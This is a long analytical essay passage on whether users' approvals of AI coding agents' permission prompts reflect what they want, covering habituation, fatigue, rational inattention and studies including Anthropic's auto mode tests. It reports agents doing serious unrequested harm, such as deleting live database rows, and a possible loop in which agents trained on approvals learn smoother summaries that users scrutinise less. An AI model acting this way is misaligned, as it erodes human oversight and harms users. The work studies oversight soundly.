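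Solove's distinction between general attitudes and specific decisions is a weaker objection to Norberg and colleagues' study, which asked about the same pieces of information both times. Still, a request from a person waiting for an answer differs from a hypothetical question on a form. The students may have said yes because refusing was awkward, or overestimated their caution when nothing was at stake. The study shows that people predicted their own behaviour poorly, but not that their behaviour was closer to their considered judgment than their predictions were.

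The people in Yan's study who chose "ask" as a standing rule might later approve nearly everything. That would be a reason to doubt that their rules predict what they'll approve. But the rules could still be a better guide than their approvals to what they want, especially if they set the rules carefully and approved the prompts in a hurry.

### When it makes sense not to read

Economics also offers a defence of approving without reading. In *Implications of rational inattention*, Sims (2003) modelled people as receiving information through a channel of limited capacity. Since they can't take in everything, they do best to direct their attention where it is most likely to change their decision. In *Rational Inattention*, a review of the research that followed, Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021) note that a person may consider only one action if information is hard enough to acquire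 or her prior belief is strong enough. For a user who has seen hundreds of harmless requests, that action may be to approve.

Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, derived a formula for how such a person chooses. With only two answers, it can be written as

odds of approving = *P* / (1 − *P*) × e^((*a* − *d*)/λ)

Here *P* is the share of such requests that she approves overall, *a* is what approving this request is really worth to her, *d* is what denying it is worth, and λ is the effort of taking in a unit of information. The first factor reflects what she expected before the prompt appeared, and the second reflects the request itself. As that effort grows, her choice depends less on the request and more on her expectations.

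The developer approved 90% of pushes, so her starting odds of approving one are 9 to 1. Suppose approving a certain bad push would leave her worse off than denying it by λ. Her odds of approving it are then 9/e, or about 3.3 to 1, so she approves it 77% of the time. If the push would leave her worse off by five times λ, the odds fall to about 0.06 to 1, and she approves it only 6% of the time. A user who allocates her attention well therefore makes most of her mistakes on requests that do little damage. If real users behaved like this, their approvals would be fairly reliable for the requests that could do the most damage.

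However, the model assumes that a user can get the information she needs if she makes the effort. A prompt that shows only `python3 setup.py` doesn't contain that information, no matter how long she studies it.

A simpler calculation shows when it makes sense to skip a prompt entirely. Suppose that the developer will approve a request unless she reads it and spots a problem. Let *p* be the chance that the request would do harm, *s* the chance that she would spot the problem by reading, *L* the loss she would suffer and *c* the cost of reading. Reading pays only if

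*p* × *s* × *L* > *c*

With a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm, a 0.8 chance of spotting it and a loss of $5,000, the expected gain from reading is

0.0001 × 0.8 × $5,000 = $0.40

If her time is worth $60 an hour, 40 cents pays for 24 seconds of it. A prompt that takes half a minute to understand costs her 50 cents to read, so she is better off skipping it. Reading 400 such prompts would cost $200 and prevent expected losses of only $160.

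A user may weigh reading an agent's requests against skipping them, and decide to approve them all unread. She then has no view about any particular request, because she would have approved it whatever it contained. Her approvals show that she thinks reading the requests isn't worth the effort. They also suggest that she expects approving such requests to do more good than harm overall, since she could have refused them all unread.

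The agent shouldn't necessarily act without asking just because she won't read the prompt. A low gain from reading doesn't always mean that an action is safe, as these hypothetical requests show.

| Request | Chance of harm | Chance of spotting it | Loss to her | Gain from reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test run | 1 in 10,000 | 0.8 | $5,000 | $0.40 |
| Install script whose contents the prompt doesn't display | 1 in 1,000 | 0.08 | $5,000 | $0.40 |
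| Push to a shared branch, where colleagues bear 95% of a $5,000 loss | 1 in 500 | 0.8 | $250 | $0.40 |
| The same push, where she bears the whole loss | 1 in 500 | 0.8 | $5,000 | $8.00 |

At 50 cents a prompt, she approves the first three without reading them and reads only the last. She skips the test run because it is safe, the install script because reading it wouldn't tell her much, and the first push because most of the damage would fall on her colleagues. The record shows the same "yes" for all three, but only the test run is a good candidate for automatic approval. The install script needs a better prompt or a review by someone who can inspect it, and her colleagues might want a say in the push.

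The calculation also depends on her estimate of the risk, which her own experience can barely test. If the chance of harm is 1 in 10,000 per prompt, she has a 96% chance of getting through 400 prompts without an accident. If it is 1 in 1,000, she still has a 67% chance. At that higher risk, reading would be worth $4 a prompt and she ought to do it, but a clean record would give her little reason to change her mind. Maćkowiak and colleagues note that rational inattention can explain why people prepare too little for rare events.

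The user also adopted her policy of skipping prompts in response to how the agent behaved at the time. Her estimate covers the mix of requests she has been getting. If a new version of the agent starts installing unfamiliar packages, her old approvals don't show that she would still skip the prompts.

This argument assumes that the user has a reason for skipping prompts. If she has just stopped noticing them, she gives the same approvals, but her approvals don't even reflect a policy.

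### Choices depend on beliefs

Philosophers raised a more basic objection to revealed preference, which is that a choice reflects a preference only in combination with a belief. Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, gave the example of Romeo, who kills himself because he believes that Juliet is dead. He could have lived with her, but nobody would conclude that he preferred death to Juliet. Hausman argued that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference, because their theories can refer to what people think and still be testable.

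Suppose a developer approves a push because she thinks the agent is working on her own branch, when it has switched to the shared one. A system that learns from the click may conclude that she is happy for the agent to push to the shared branch, but she has shown only that she would accept a push to her own.

Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that beliefs matter but argues that the theory survives if we describe the options as the person choosing saw them. In Beck's account, Thoma requires the description to fit what the person believes about her actions and their consequences, and to include any feature that would change her choice if she believed it was present. Described this way, Romeo chose death over life without Juliet, and the developer approved a push to her own branch. Both choices then make sense, and preferences can still be patterns in choices.

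Beck objects to the second condition because knowing which features would change a person's choice requires knowing what motivates her, and the theory was supposed to work without that knowledge. The objection seems right to me for economics, but it matters less for permissions, because a designer has no reason to avoid talking about motives. It matters more that Thoma and Hausman agree we need to know what the user believed.

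An ordinary approval record stores what the prompt displayed, which is a fair guide to what the user believed she was approving if she read it. If she didn't, the system still treats her approval as a choice about that request.

### Choices depend on circumstances

Sen (1973) objected in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* that people may act from motives other than their preferences among outcomes. His example was the prisoners' dilemma, in which each of two prisoners would get a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does. Suppose both stay silent because they think it wrong to betray a partner. An observer who infers their preferences from their silence will misunderstand how they rank the outcomes.

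In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen complained that economists give a person one preference ordering and expect it to reflect her interests, represent her welfare, summarise what she thinks should happen and describe what she actually does. An approval can match some of these and not others. The developer might approve a push because her manager wants daily updates, although she thinks the code isn't ready and expects to spend the evening fixing it. Her click records what she did, but it is a poor guide to her interests or her opinion of the code.

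A defender of approvals can reply that a preference, as Hausman understands it, is a person's overall comparison of her options, taking everything into account, including moral reasons and other people's demands. On that view, the developer did prefer to approve the push, given her manager's instructions. This keeps the link between choice and preference, but it makes the preference depend on her circumstances. If her manager stops asking for daily updates, her past approvals no longer show what she prefers.

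Beck makes a similar point with an example from Thoma. A woman drinks coffee on most days because she likes the taste, but drinks tea before an important meeting to keep calm. Someone who observes her only on days without meetings will conclude that she always prefers coffee. That conclusion fits every choice they observed, but it is wrong on days when she has an important meeting. Similarly, an agent that has only seen a developer approve pushes on ordinary days could wrongly conclude that the developer would also want a push the day before a major release.

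Kőszegi and Rabin (2007) accept that choices alone don't separate what people want from the mistakes they make, but argue that economists can infer both from choices if they add assumptions about how people go wrong. For approval records, the most important assumptions are about how often users read the prompts and how quickly they stop reading when the prompts keep coming.

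## Why do people stop reading repeated prompts?

A developer who approves a push without weighing it may have seen the same prompt hundreds of times. She may also be tired, in a hurry, or used to an agent whose requests are almost always harmless, or she may have read the prompt and not understood it. People often call all of this "approval fatigue", but it matters which of the five causes is present, because they go away under different conditions. The evidence is stronger for some causes than for others, and the evidence for tiredness, which gave the problem its name, is some of the most disputed.

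### Getting used to a warning

Habituation means that people respond less to something because it keeps recurring. One long-standing theory holds that people form a mental model of a thing when they first see it and unconsciously compare it with that model each time they see it again. If it matches, they respond less.

People start to pay less attention to security warnings almost at once. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, scanned people's brains while they looked at warnings and found that activity in the visual processing centres dropped sharply at the second exposure. Anderson, Jenkins and colleagues (2016), in *Your Memory is Working Against You*, tracked eye movements and found that people looked at fewer points on a warning as it was repeated.

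In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) showed fifteen people pictures of warnings and of ordinary software while they lay in a brain scanner for about half an hour on each of five consecutive days. Their eyes rested on an average of 9.1 points per warning on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. The researchers added new pictures every day so they could distinguish habituation from a general loss of attention as people tired.

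Within a single day, attention fell by about 0.25 points with each repetition of a warning, or about 0.76 points over three repetitions. By the next day's session, people had regained about 0.37 points, roughly half of what they had lost.

People could look less at a warning and still obey it, so Vance and colleagues also ran a three-week field experiment. They built an app store and asked 102 students to install and rank three apps from it every weekday on their own phones. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told the students to reject any app that requested any of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or recording from the microphone at any time. In the first days, the students rejected 87% of these apps. By the end, students who always saw the same warning design rejected only 55%.

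Most of the other causes can't easily explain this decline. The students saw fewer than five warnings a day, probably too few to exhaust them. They had passed a quiz on the four forbidden permissions, so they knew what to look for, and 37% of the warnings contained one, so danger was common. Nothing bad happened when they ignored a warning, so they may have learned that the apps were safe rather than become habituated to the warnings. But ignoring warnings was just as harmless for a second group of students, whose warnings kept changing in appearance, and they still rejected 76% of risky apps at the end. The appearance of the warnings therefore accounts for a large part of the decline.

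Time off helped here too. In the researchers' statistical model, a break of a day or more multiplied the odds that a student would reject a risky app by about 2.2. That is enough to offset the drop from 29 additional warnings, although the estimate is imprecise.

### What brought attention back

The changing warnings came in 16 designs, half of them animated, and each student saw a new set of four every four days. The changes slowed habituation, but rejections still fell by 11 percentage points in three weeks. They also did not make attention recover any faster between days.

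A designer can also make people do something before they can say yes. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Your Attention Please* by paying people to answer the same dialog box as many times as they could in five minutes. At first, "yes" was the only answer available, and one field showed how many boxes they had answered. Then that field changed to an instruction to click "no".

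| What drew attention to the field | Clicked "no" the first time |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 14% |
| Yellow text on black | 15% |
| Moving highlight, with a delay before "yes" would work | 59% |
| Having to swipe the mouse across the field | 58% |
| Having to retype the field | 73% |

By then, colour alone did not help. The same yellow text had seemed to work in an earlier experiment, where each person saw only one dialog box. Of the people who saw the yellow text, 39% installed software from a suspicious publisher, compared with 61% of those who saw the plain box. A test that shows people a prompt once can therefore make a design look much more effective than it will be after a week of use.

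Forced interaction still worked after a few minutes of intense repetition, which is all that Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested. They hoped that people would get faster at swiping with practice, but someone who swipes quickly out of habit may no longer look at the words underneath. Retyping is harder to do blindly, but it was also the slowest method. *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), by the same group, tested four frequencies of repetition. Showing a dialog more often cut to a third the share of people who noticed a change at once, according to the summary by Vance and colleagues.

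### Tired judges and tired nurses

Fatigue is a decline in the quality of decisions through sustained effort. Unlike habituation, it should affect decisions of every kind, including unfamiliar ones.

The best-known evidence is a study of Israeli parole hearings, *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011). It covered 1,112 rulings by eight judges, who heard about 23 cases a day and took two breaks to eat. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end, then about 65% again after the break. Danziger and colleagues suggested that after making many decisions, judges chose the easier answer, which was to refuse and leave the prisoner where he was. Consistent with this, refusals took 5.2 minutes on average, compared with 7.4 for favourable rulings. For someone answering an agent's prompts, the easier answer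 is usually yes, so the same theory predicts more approvals as the day goes on.

Critics doubted that late cases in a session were comparable to early ones. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings and learned that prisoners without a lawyer, who are less likely to get parole, usually went last. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained when they accounted for legal representation.

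Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, showed that a judge who never tires could produce a similar pattern. Suppose that she would grant 36% of all requests, and that she avoids starting a case she can't finish before her break. With 15 minutes left she can start almost any case. With five minutes left, only 12% of the cases she would grant are short enough, compared with 46% of those she would refuse. The share of favourable rulings among the cases she can still hear is then

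(0.36 × 0.12) / (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) ≈ 0.13

The share of favorable rulings therefore falls from 36% to 13%, even though the judge decides every case correctly. It rises again at the start of the next session because the longer cases are held until after the break. This explanation requires someone to guess roughly how long a case will take, and Danziger and colleagues say the judges knew nothing about the next case. But Glöckner found that a decline could appear even without such foresight, partly because the original analysis left out the last 5% of cases in each session.

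Newer data from the same parole boards suggest that the order of cases does matter, but less than it first seemed. In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) examined 804 other rulings, included the cases at the end of each session, and found a decline from about 60% to about 30%. The four researchers, two of whom had worked on the original study, also tested several of Glöckner's predictions and found little sign that judges were planning around their breaks. They don't claim to know why the decline occurs, and mention hunger and bad mood as alternatives to mental fatigue.

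The theory behind the original explanation, ego depletion, has held up less well. Under this theory, decisions and self-control draw on a limited mental resource. When 23 laboratories jointly tested it on 2,142 people, the average effect was 0.04 standard deviations, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Glöckner estimates the effect in the parole study at 1.96 standard deviations, so ego depletion would be a surprising explanation for it.

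Researchers still study decision fatigue, mostly in medicine. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* (2026) covers 23 articles, 13 of them on health care. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* (2026) cites as background the frequent finding that doctors prescribe more antibiotics later in their shifts. But a doctor's afternoon patients may differ from her morning ones, and most researchers in this field did not commit to a hypothesis before looking at their data.

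Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid both problems in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*. They studied 231,076 calls to a Swedish medical advice line, where nurses rate how urgently each caller needs care, and they fixed their analysis before they had access to the data. The morning and afternoon shifts overlap in the early afternoon, and callers reach whichever nurse is free. By then, nurses on the morning shift had worked 6.5 hours and taken about 26 calls, while those on the afternoon shift had worked about half an hour and taken four.

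The tired nurses didn't rate callers as meaningfully more urgent or give their own most common rating meaningfully more often. If decisions deteriorate with effort, they should have done both, the first in order to be safe. Nurses also didn't decide differently just before a break than just after one. In all four tests, the data were at least 22 times more likely if tiredness made no difference than if it had the predicted effect.

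Andersson and colleagues could easily have reached the opposite conclusion if they had ignored who calls at different hours. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around eight in the morning and 21.1% at around midnight. Different people call at midnight, when other clinics are closed, so the increase can't simply be attributed to fatigue.

The result is relevant to approvals because a designer would worry that a user who has answered prompts all day will fall back on their usual answer. It doesn't settle the matter, because the researchers inferred tiredness from hours and calls rather than asking the nurses how they felt. A nurse also has a patient on the line and software that guides her through the symptoms, while a developer can dismiss a prompt in a second. Fatigue may still affect approvals, but a designer shouldn't infer this just from a rise in the approval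 rate in the afternoon.

### When danger is rare

People searching for something that rarely appears tend to miss it when it does, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) reports that the effect also occurs in trained radiologists, airport security staff and drivers. Targets appear in well under 1% of cases in cancer screening and baggage checks, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026).

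In search tasks, people who repeatedly press the button for "nothing there" may start pressing it too soon, which *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) describes as a cause of missed targets in some circumstances. Their minds may also wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026), Dewis, Hout and colleagues had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most of the missed rare targets to mind wandering.

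The effect is hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues tried remedies including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017), the only remedy that worked was bursts of trials in which targets were common and people learned whether they had answered correctly. These bursts also led people to raise more false alarms.

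In most of these experiments, people look for a shape or an object in an image. Reading a command is a different task, so the exact percentages may not carry over. If they did, 1,000 requests from two hypothetical agents would turn out as follows.

| | Careless agent | Careful agent |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 500 | 10 |
| Share the user misses | 7% | 30% |
| Harmful requests approved | 35 | 3 |

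The user is much safer with the careful agent because it makes so few harmful requests. But she is about four times as likely to approve each harmful request it does make as she would be with the less careful agent. Nearly all her approvals of the careful agent's requests are correct, but each one is weaker evidence that she would have objected to something harmful.

### Hurry and misunderstanding

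Time pressure is the most obvious cause but has the least direct evidence. Everyone in the dialog box experiment was in a hurry, with five minutes to answer as many boxes as possible, so there is no way to tell how much of their inattention came from haste. The practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed described a need to keep moving, but the interviews did not measure its effect.

According to the theory of rational inattention, people read a prompt only when they expect reading it to be worth more than the time it takes. If a deadline raises the value of a developer's time from $60 to $300 an hour, spending half a minute on a prompt costs her $2.50 instead of 50 cents. She will then skip prompts that are worth only $1 or $2 to her to read, although she would read them on a quiet day. She should still read those where a mistake would be expensive.

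Giving people more time to read a prompt doesn't necessarily make them read it. In another of Bravo-Lillo and colleagues' experiments, an online game asked for permission either to store a cookie, which is harmless, or to access every file on the computer. People had to wait either five or ten seconds before they could agree. With the longer wait, fewer people granted access to all their files (19% instead of 27%), but fewer also allowed the cookie (24% instead of 36%). Each group had fewer than 40 people, but the longer wait seems to have made people less willing to agree to either request without making them better at telling the two apart.

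Misunderstanding differs from the other causes because a person can pay full attention and still approve something she would refuse if she understood it. In a 2012 study of Android permissions, Felt and colleagues found that only 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions when they installed an app. Only 3% of the people who took their online survey correctly answered all three questions about what permissions mean.

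Bravo-Lillo and colleagues sent people to a game website that appeared to need a Microsoft program. Some saw a request to install software from "Microsoft Corporation", and others saw one from "Miicr0s0ft Corporation". With an ordinary dialog box, 63% installed the first and 61% installed the second. Most of those who installed the suspicious version could not pick its publisher from a list afterwards, which suggests that they hadn't read the name, rather than that they had read it and failed to understand the risk.

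Other people had to retype the publisher's name before they could install the software. Of the 96 who had to type the misspelt name, 31 installed the program anyway. Of these, 23 later identified the name correctly, so they had noticed it, and paying more attention would not have changed their answers. In pilot tests, people who noticed the name and went ahead often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software. Some may have deliberately decided to take the risk, but others were relying on protection that might not have worked.

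A coding agent makes this problem worse, because a request such as `python3 setup.py` is more obscure than a misspelt name.

### From warnings to agents

Security warnings interrupt people occasionally, but an agent may ask for approval all day. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this frequency makes the older findings more worrying. Their position paper draws on research into automation and attention and reports no new experiments.

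An agent's user has to finish her own task while judging whether each of the agent's steps is safe, often from a long and fast-moving stream of plans and commands. The more the agent does, the less practice she gets in the work itself, and the less she knows about the work's current state when she has to step in. Mitchell and colleagues write that "oversight degrades the overseer," a stronger statement of the problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation.

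Their most important argument for anyone who wants to learn from approvals is that inattention can create a feedback loop. A tired or distracted user approves a plan because its explanation reads smoothly. If developers treat the approval as a sign of success and train the agent on it, the agent may learn to produce more confident summaries and simpler-looking plans, which users scrutinize even less. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever developers reward approval and approval no longer depends on careful review. Inattention would then change the prompts themselves, as well as the record of how people answered them.

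Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a possibility, and it is plausible. Their treatment of fatigue is less convincing. They call fatigue a "physiological inevitability" and recommend enforced breaks, but people can feel tired without deciding differently, as the Swedish nurses apparently did. Breaks may still reduce habituation, since attention to warnings partly recovers overnight, but the experiments on warnings did not test whether a half-hour break is enough.

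Mitchell and colleagues also propose watching for signs that a user has stopped reviewing, such as approvals that get faster while the approval rate stays the same. But a user who has learned where to look on a familiar prompt would show the same change. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge a different problem, that such monitoring amounts to workplace surveillance and employers could use the data to judge performance.

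### What each cause would leave in an approval record

Approvals don't come labelled with their causes, but each cause predicts that careful answers will return under different conditions.

| Cause | What should bring careful answers back | What should not |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Time away from the prompt (in part), or a new design | A quiet day with the same prompts |
| Fatigue | Rest from all demanding work | A new design |
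| Rare danger | A period in which bad requests are common and the user learns of her mistakes | Rest |
| Hurry | The end of the deadline | A new design |
| Misunderstanding | A clear account of what the action will do | Rest, a new design or more time |

These are predictions, and only those for habituation are based on experiments that followed people over several days or weeks. The causes can also combine. For example, a developer who is used to a prompt may skip it more quickly on the day of a release.

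The developer with 400 prompts refused two pushes, both among the first ten prompts of the day. If she answered 40 prompts a day for ten days, and her pushes were spread evenly over each day, this would happen by chance about once in 16 times, so the timing is at most suggestive. Habituation and fatigue could both explain it, because a night's sleep rests her and also gives her a break from prompts. Showing her a prompt with an unfamiliar design late in the afternoon could help tell them apart. If she has got used to the old design, she should start reading again, but if she is tired, she should skip the new one too. It would also help to test her after an afternoon of difficult work without the agent, which should tire her without habituating her to its prompts.

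The actions may also change over the day, as the callers to the Swedish advice line did. Her riskiest pushes might come in the morning because she uploads the previous evening's unfinished work. Like Glöckner's judge, she might also leave any push that needs thought until the next day, so that her late approvals would be easy and sound.

If a user stops reading prompts because she is in a hurry, her answers should get faster before a release and slow down afterwards, however many prompts she has already seen that day. The effect of danger being rare is harder to see, because it changes how often she catches bad requests, and a record of her answers doesn't identify which requests were bad. If a new version of the agent started making mistakes often and she found out, she should catch a larger share of them than she did when they were rare.

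Misunderstanding is the hardest cause to detect from approval records. A developer who has never known what `python3 setup.py` can do will approve it even when well rested, however the prompt is designed, and so will a developer who knows exactly what it does and is happy for the agent to run it.

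## How carefully do people approve what AI agents do?

Most of the experiments on inattention used security warnings, medical calls or images. Researchers and companies have since begun to measure how people respond to AI agents, and the best-known figures come from Claude Code. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode, in which a model, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the announcement, reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts.

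Users reject plans much more often than permission prompts, turning down 39% of them. A plan describes how the agent intends to carry out a whole task, and the user reads it before the work starts. Anthropic accepts that most permission prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but argues that their high approval rate suggests many users are clicking by reflex.

### What a 97% approval rate can show

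An approval rate depends on the requests as well as on the people answering them. Let *b* be the share of requests that users would refuse if they considered them, and *r* the share that they actually refuse. If they never refuse a request they would want, the share of unwanted requests they catch is

*r* / *b*

Claude Code users refuse 3% of requests, so *r* is 0.03, but nobody has published a value for *b*.

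| Share of requests that users would refuse on reflection | Share of those that they catch |
|---|---|
| 3% | 100% |
| 6% | 50% |
| 30% | 10% |

The 97% figure is consistent with every row of the table. Some evidence suggests that *b* is small. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use its models as agents, reports that only 0.8% of agent actions on the company's public interface for developers appeared irreversible. An action can be unwanted without being irreversible, so this figure can't supply the value missing from the table. But it suggests that someone who read every prompt would still approve nearly all of them.

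A developer may also refuse a harmless command because she wants the agent to do the job another way, so the 3% doesn't measure how often users catch dangerous ones.

Anthropic had earlier put the approval rate at 93%. If both figures measure the same thing, the refusal rate fell from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less careful, but the agent may also have made fewer bad requests, or a different mix of people may have been answering.

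The comparison with plans is weaker than it looks. A plan contains many decisions, and a user who dislikes one of them may reject the whole plan to have it revised. Suppose she objects to 3% of steps, whether they come up in a plan or in a prompt, and that a plan has 16 independent steps. She will then reject

1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 39%

of plans while approving 97% of prompts, with exactly the same level of care. Real plans vary in length and their steps aren't independent, but the arithmetic shows how far apart the two rates can be without any difference in attention. Rejecting a plan also costs less, because the agent hasn't done any work yet. And a user who has approved a plan has already agreed to much of what the later prompts will ask about.

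The 39% figure shows that Claude Code's users don't accept everything the agent proposes, but it can't show that they stop thinking when a prompt appears.

### One dangerous command

Researchers can measure whether people catch dangerous requests only if they know which requests are dangerous. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work with the agent in an environment set up for this purpose. The testers knew that they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour the study measured.

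Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, which blocked 937 (89%).

Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

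| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The 800 commands in the lower left suggest that the danger was usually recognisable, at least to a reviewer that knows what commands do. Some dangerous commands were evidently harder to spot than others, since testers caught 15% of those that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed.

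Testers who saw the dangerous prompt early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Either habituation or fatigue would produce such a drop, and it is the most direct evidence so far that people approve an agent's requests less carefully as the requests accumulate.

But the testers who answered 50 prompts may not have been like the others. Anthropic does not report whether chance decided when the dangerous prompt appeared, and a tester who clicks quickly gets through more prompts. Suppose that there are only two kinds of tester, careful ones who catch 25% of dangerous commands and hasty ones who catch 3%, and that neither kind changes during a session. If 7 in 11 of the early group are careful but only 1 in 11 of the late group, the two groups will catch

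(7 × 25% + 4 × 3%) / 11 = 17%

(1 × 25% + 10 × 3%) / 11 = 5%

This reproduces the reported decline even though nobody became less attentive. Randomly assigning the moment of the swap would weaken this explanation, but would not rule it out if some testers finished before their assigned moment.

Even early in their sessions, five in six testers approved the dangerous command, so most of the failure can't have come from answering a long run of prompts that day. They may have brought habits from their own work, or not known what the command did. They may also have reasonably judged that nothing in a test environment was worth protecting. Approving the deletion of a research vendor's files doesn't show that someone would let an agent delete her own.

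Being evaluated could instead make people more careful than usual. It could also make them hurry to finish the coding task, which they presumably thought was being judged. The net effect is unclear, so the figure for developers working on their own projects could be higher or lower than 13.6%.

Anthropic published the experiment to justify a new default, and a low score for human reviewers helps its case. Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused harmless prompts, or how often auto mode would have blocked harmless commands in the same sessions. Those rates matter because a reviewer that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. In Anthropic's earlier test on 10,000 of its employees' real actions, auto mode wrongly blocked only 0.4%. But it also missed 17% of a small set of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far. Anthropic wrote then that auto mode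 was "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully.

Outside commentators responded mostly to the security claims. In his blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe. He wanted more independent confirmation of the claim that auto mode resists malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads.

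From May to June 2026, Anthropic also examined real work sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, and had a model grade how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions that used manual approval, the agent did serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. In auto mode the figure was 2.4%. But users chose the mode themselves, and may have chosen differently for risky work. Some of the harmful actions in the manual sessions may also have run under a standing rule, without anyone clicking "yes" to them.

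### When bad requests are common

In two smaller experiments, neither run by a company that sells agents, people refused far more often. Each experiment differs from the tester study in several ways, so the table can't show what caused the difference in refusals.

| Experiment | People answering ordinary prompts | Bad requests | Share of bad requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One per session | 13.6% |
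| Hossain and colleagues | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Yan | 34 people outside the software industry | 7 of 18 | 60% |

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. A quarter of the volunteers saw a conventional prompt with a short description of the action. They approved 92% of the safe requests and 55% of the unsafe ones, typically spending about 16 seconds on each decision. Unsafe requests were common, and these volunteers had few prompts to answer and no other task to finish, all of which should have helped them.

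They still approved more than half of the unsafe requests, and many of their mistakes seem to have come from the prompts. In one scenario, a user tells the agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Several steps later, the agent has copied the raw invoice rows into `report.csv` and asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, so the user sees no reason in the prompt to object.

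Hossain and colleagues gave another group the same requests, along with the user's original instruction, the relevant history, and a one-sentence summary of the action's overall effect. This group approved 24% of the unsafe requests. Nobody in either group had answered more than a handful of prompts, so accumulated fatigue can't explain the 31-percentage-point difference between the groups. Some approvals that look careless in a record are the best decision the person could make with the information shown.

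Yan's participants supervised a simulated day in which 7 of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. When participants had to approve every action, they let through 40% of the ones that went beyond the request. The rate ranged from 21% for announcing publicly that the user was travelling to 88% for phoning the airport to confirm a flight. Many people would be glad of the phone call, so approving something outside the task isn't necessarily a mistake. Participants had judged a few of the actions before the day began, and what happened with those actions matched their stated preferences about 75% of the time.

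People answered the same requests differently under a different system. Participants who had first set standing rules saw a prompt only where they had chosen "ask", and they approved 67% of the out-of-scope actions that reached them. The strictest people had ruled those actions out and never saw the prompts, but that doesn't fully explain the difference, because counting every "never" as a refusal still gives an approval rate of 133 out of 230, or 58%. Yan recruited part of this group later and without random assignment, so the two groups may have already differed. Even so, a program that learned from one group's approvals would infer noticeably more permissive preferences than one that learned from the other's.

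### What practitioners say about their own approvals

Experiments with planted or scripted requests show what people miss, but not what they were doing when they missed it. Salerno and colleagues asked people how they handle permission requests. Of the 115 survey respondents, 107 answered these questions, and they could choose more than one answer. 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

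Salerno and colleagues suspect that more of their respondents had become careless than admitted it. The gap between the 47.7% and the testers' 13.6% doesn't prove that practitioners overrate themselves, because the two figures come from different people and the testers had little to protect. Salerno and colleagues also recruited volunteers through professional contacts and social media, and people with strong opinions about permissions are more likely to answer such a survey.

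Interviewees gave at least three reasons for paying less attention. One practitioner was wary at first, but kept seeing similar requests and "stopped caring". Another said they had three hours to deliver something and decided not to read anything. Others stepped back after the agent had done well several times, which 31.8% of survey respondents also reported. Only the last is a reason for the agent to assume more permission. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences. They base this on accounts like these, which show that people approve for other reasons but not how often.

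Among practitioners, 76.6% also said they look more closely when an agent asks to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. If they do, some approvals in a single user's record are better evidence of what that user wants than others. For the developer with 400 prompts, her approvals of 18 pushes would be better evidence than her 300 approvals of file reads and test runs.

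This kind of selective reading works only if the user notices that a request is risky. A quarter of respondents said they focus on the command or the title of the prompt. That is enough to spot an obvious deletion, but not one inside a script. Even when the testers were shown a clearly dangerous command, most approved it.

### Trust and habituation

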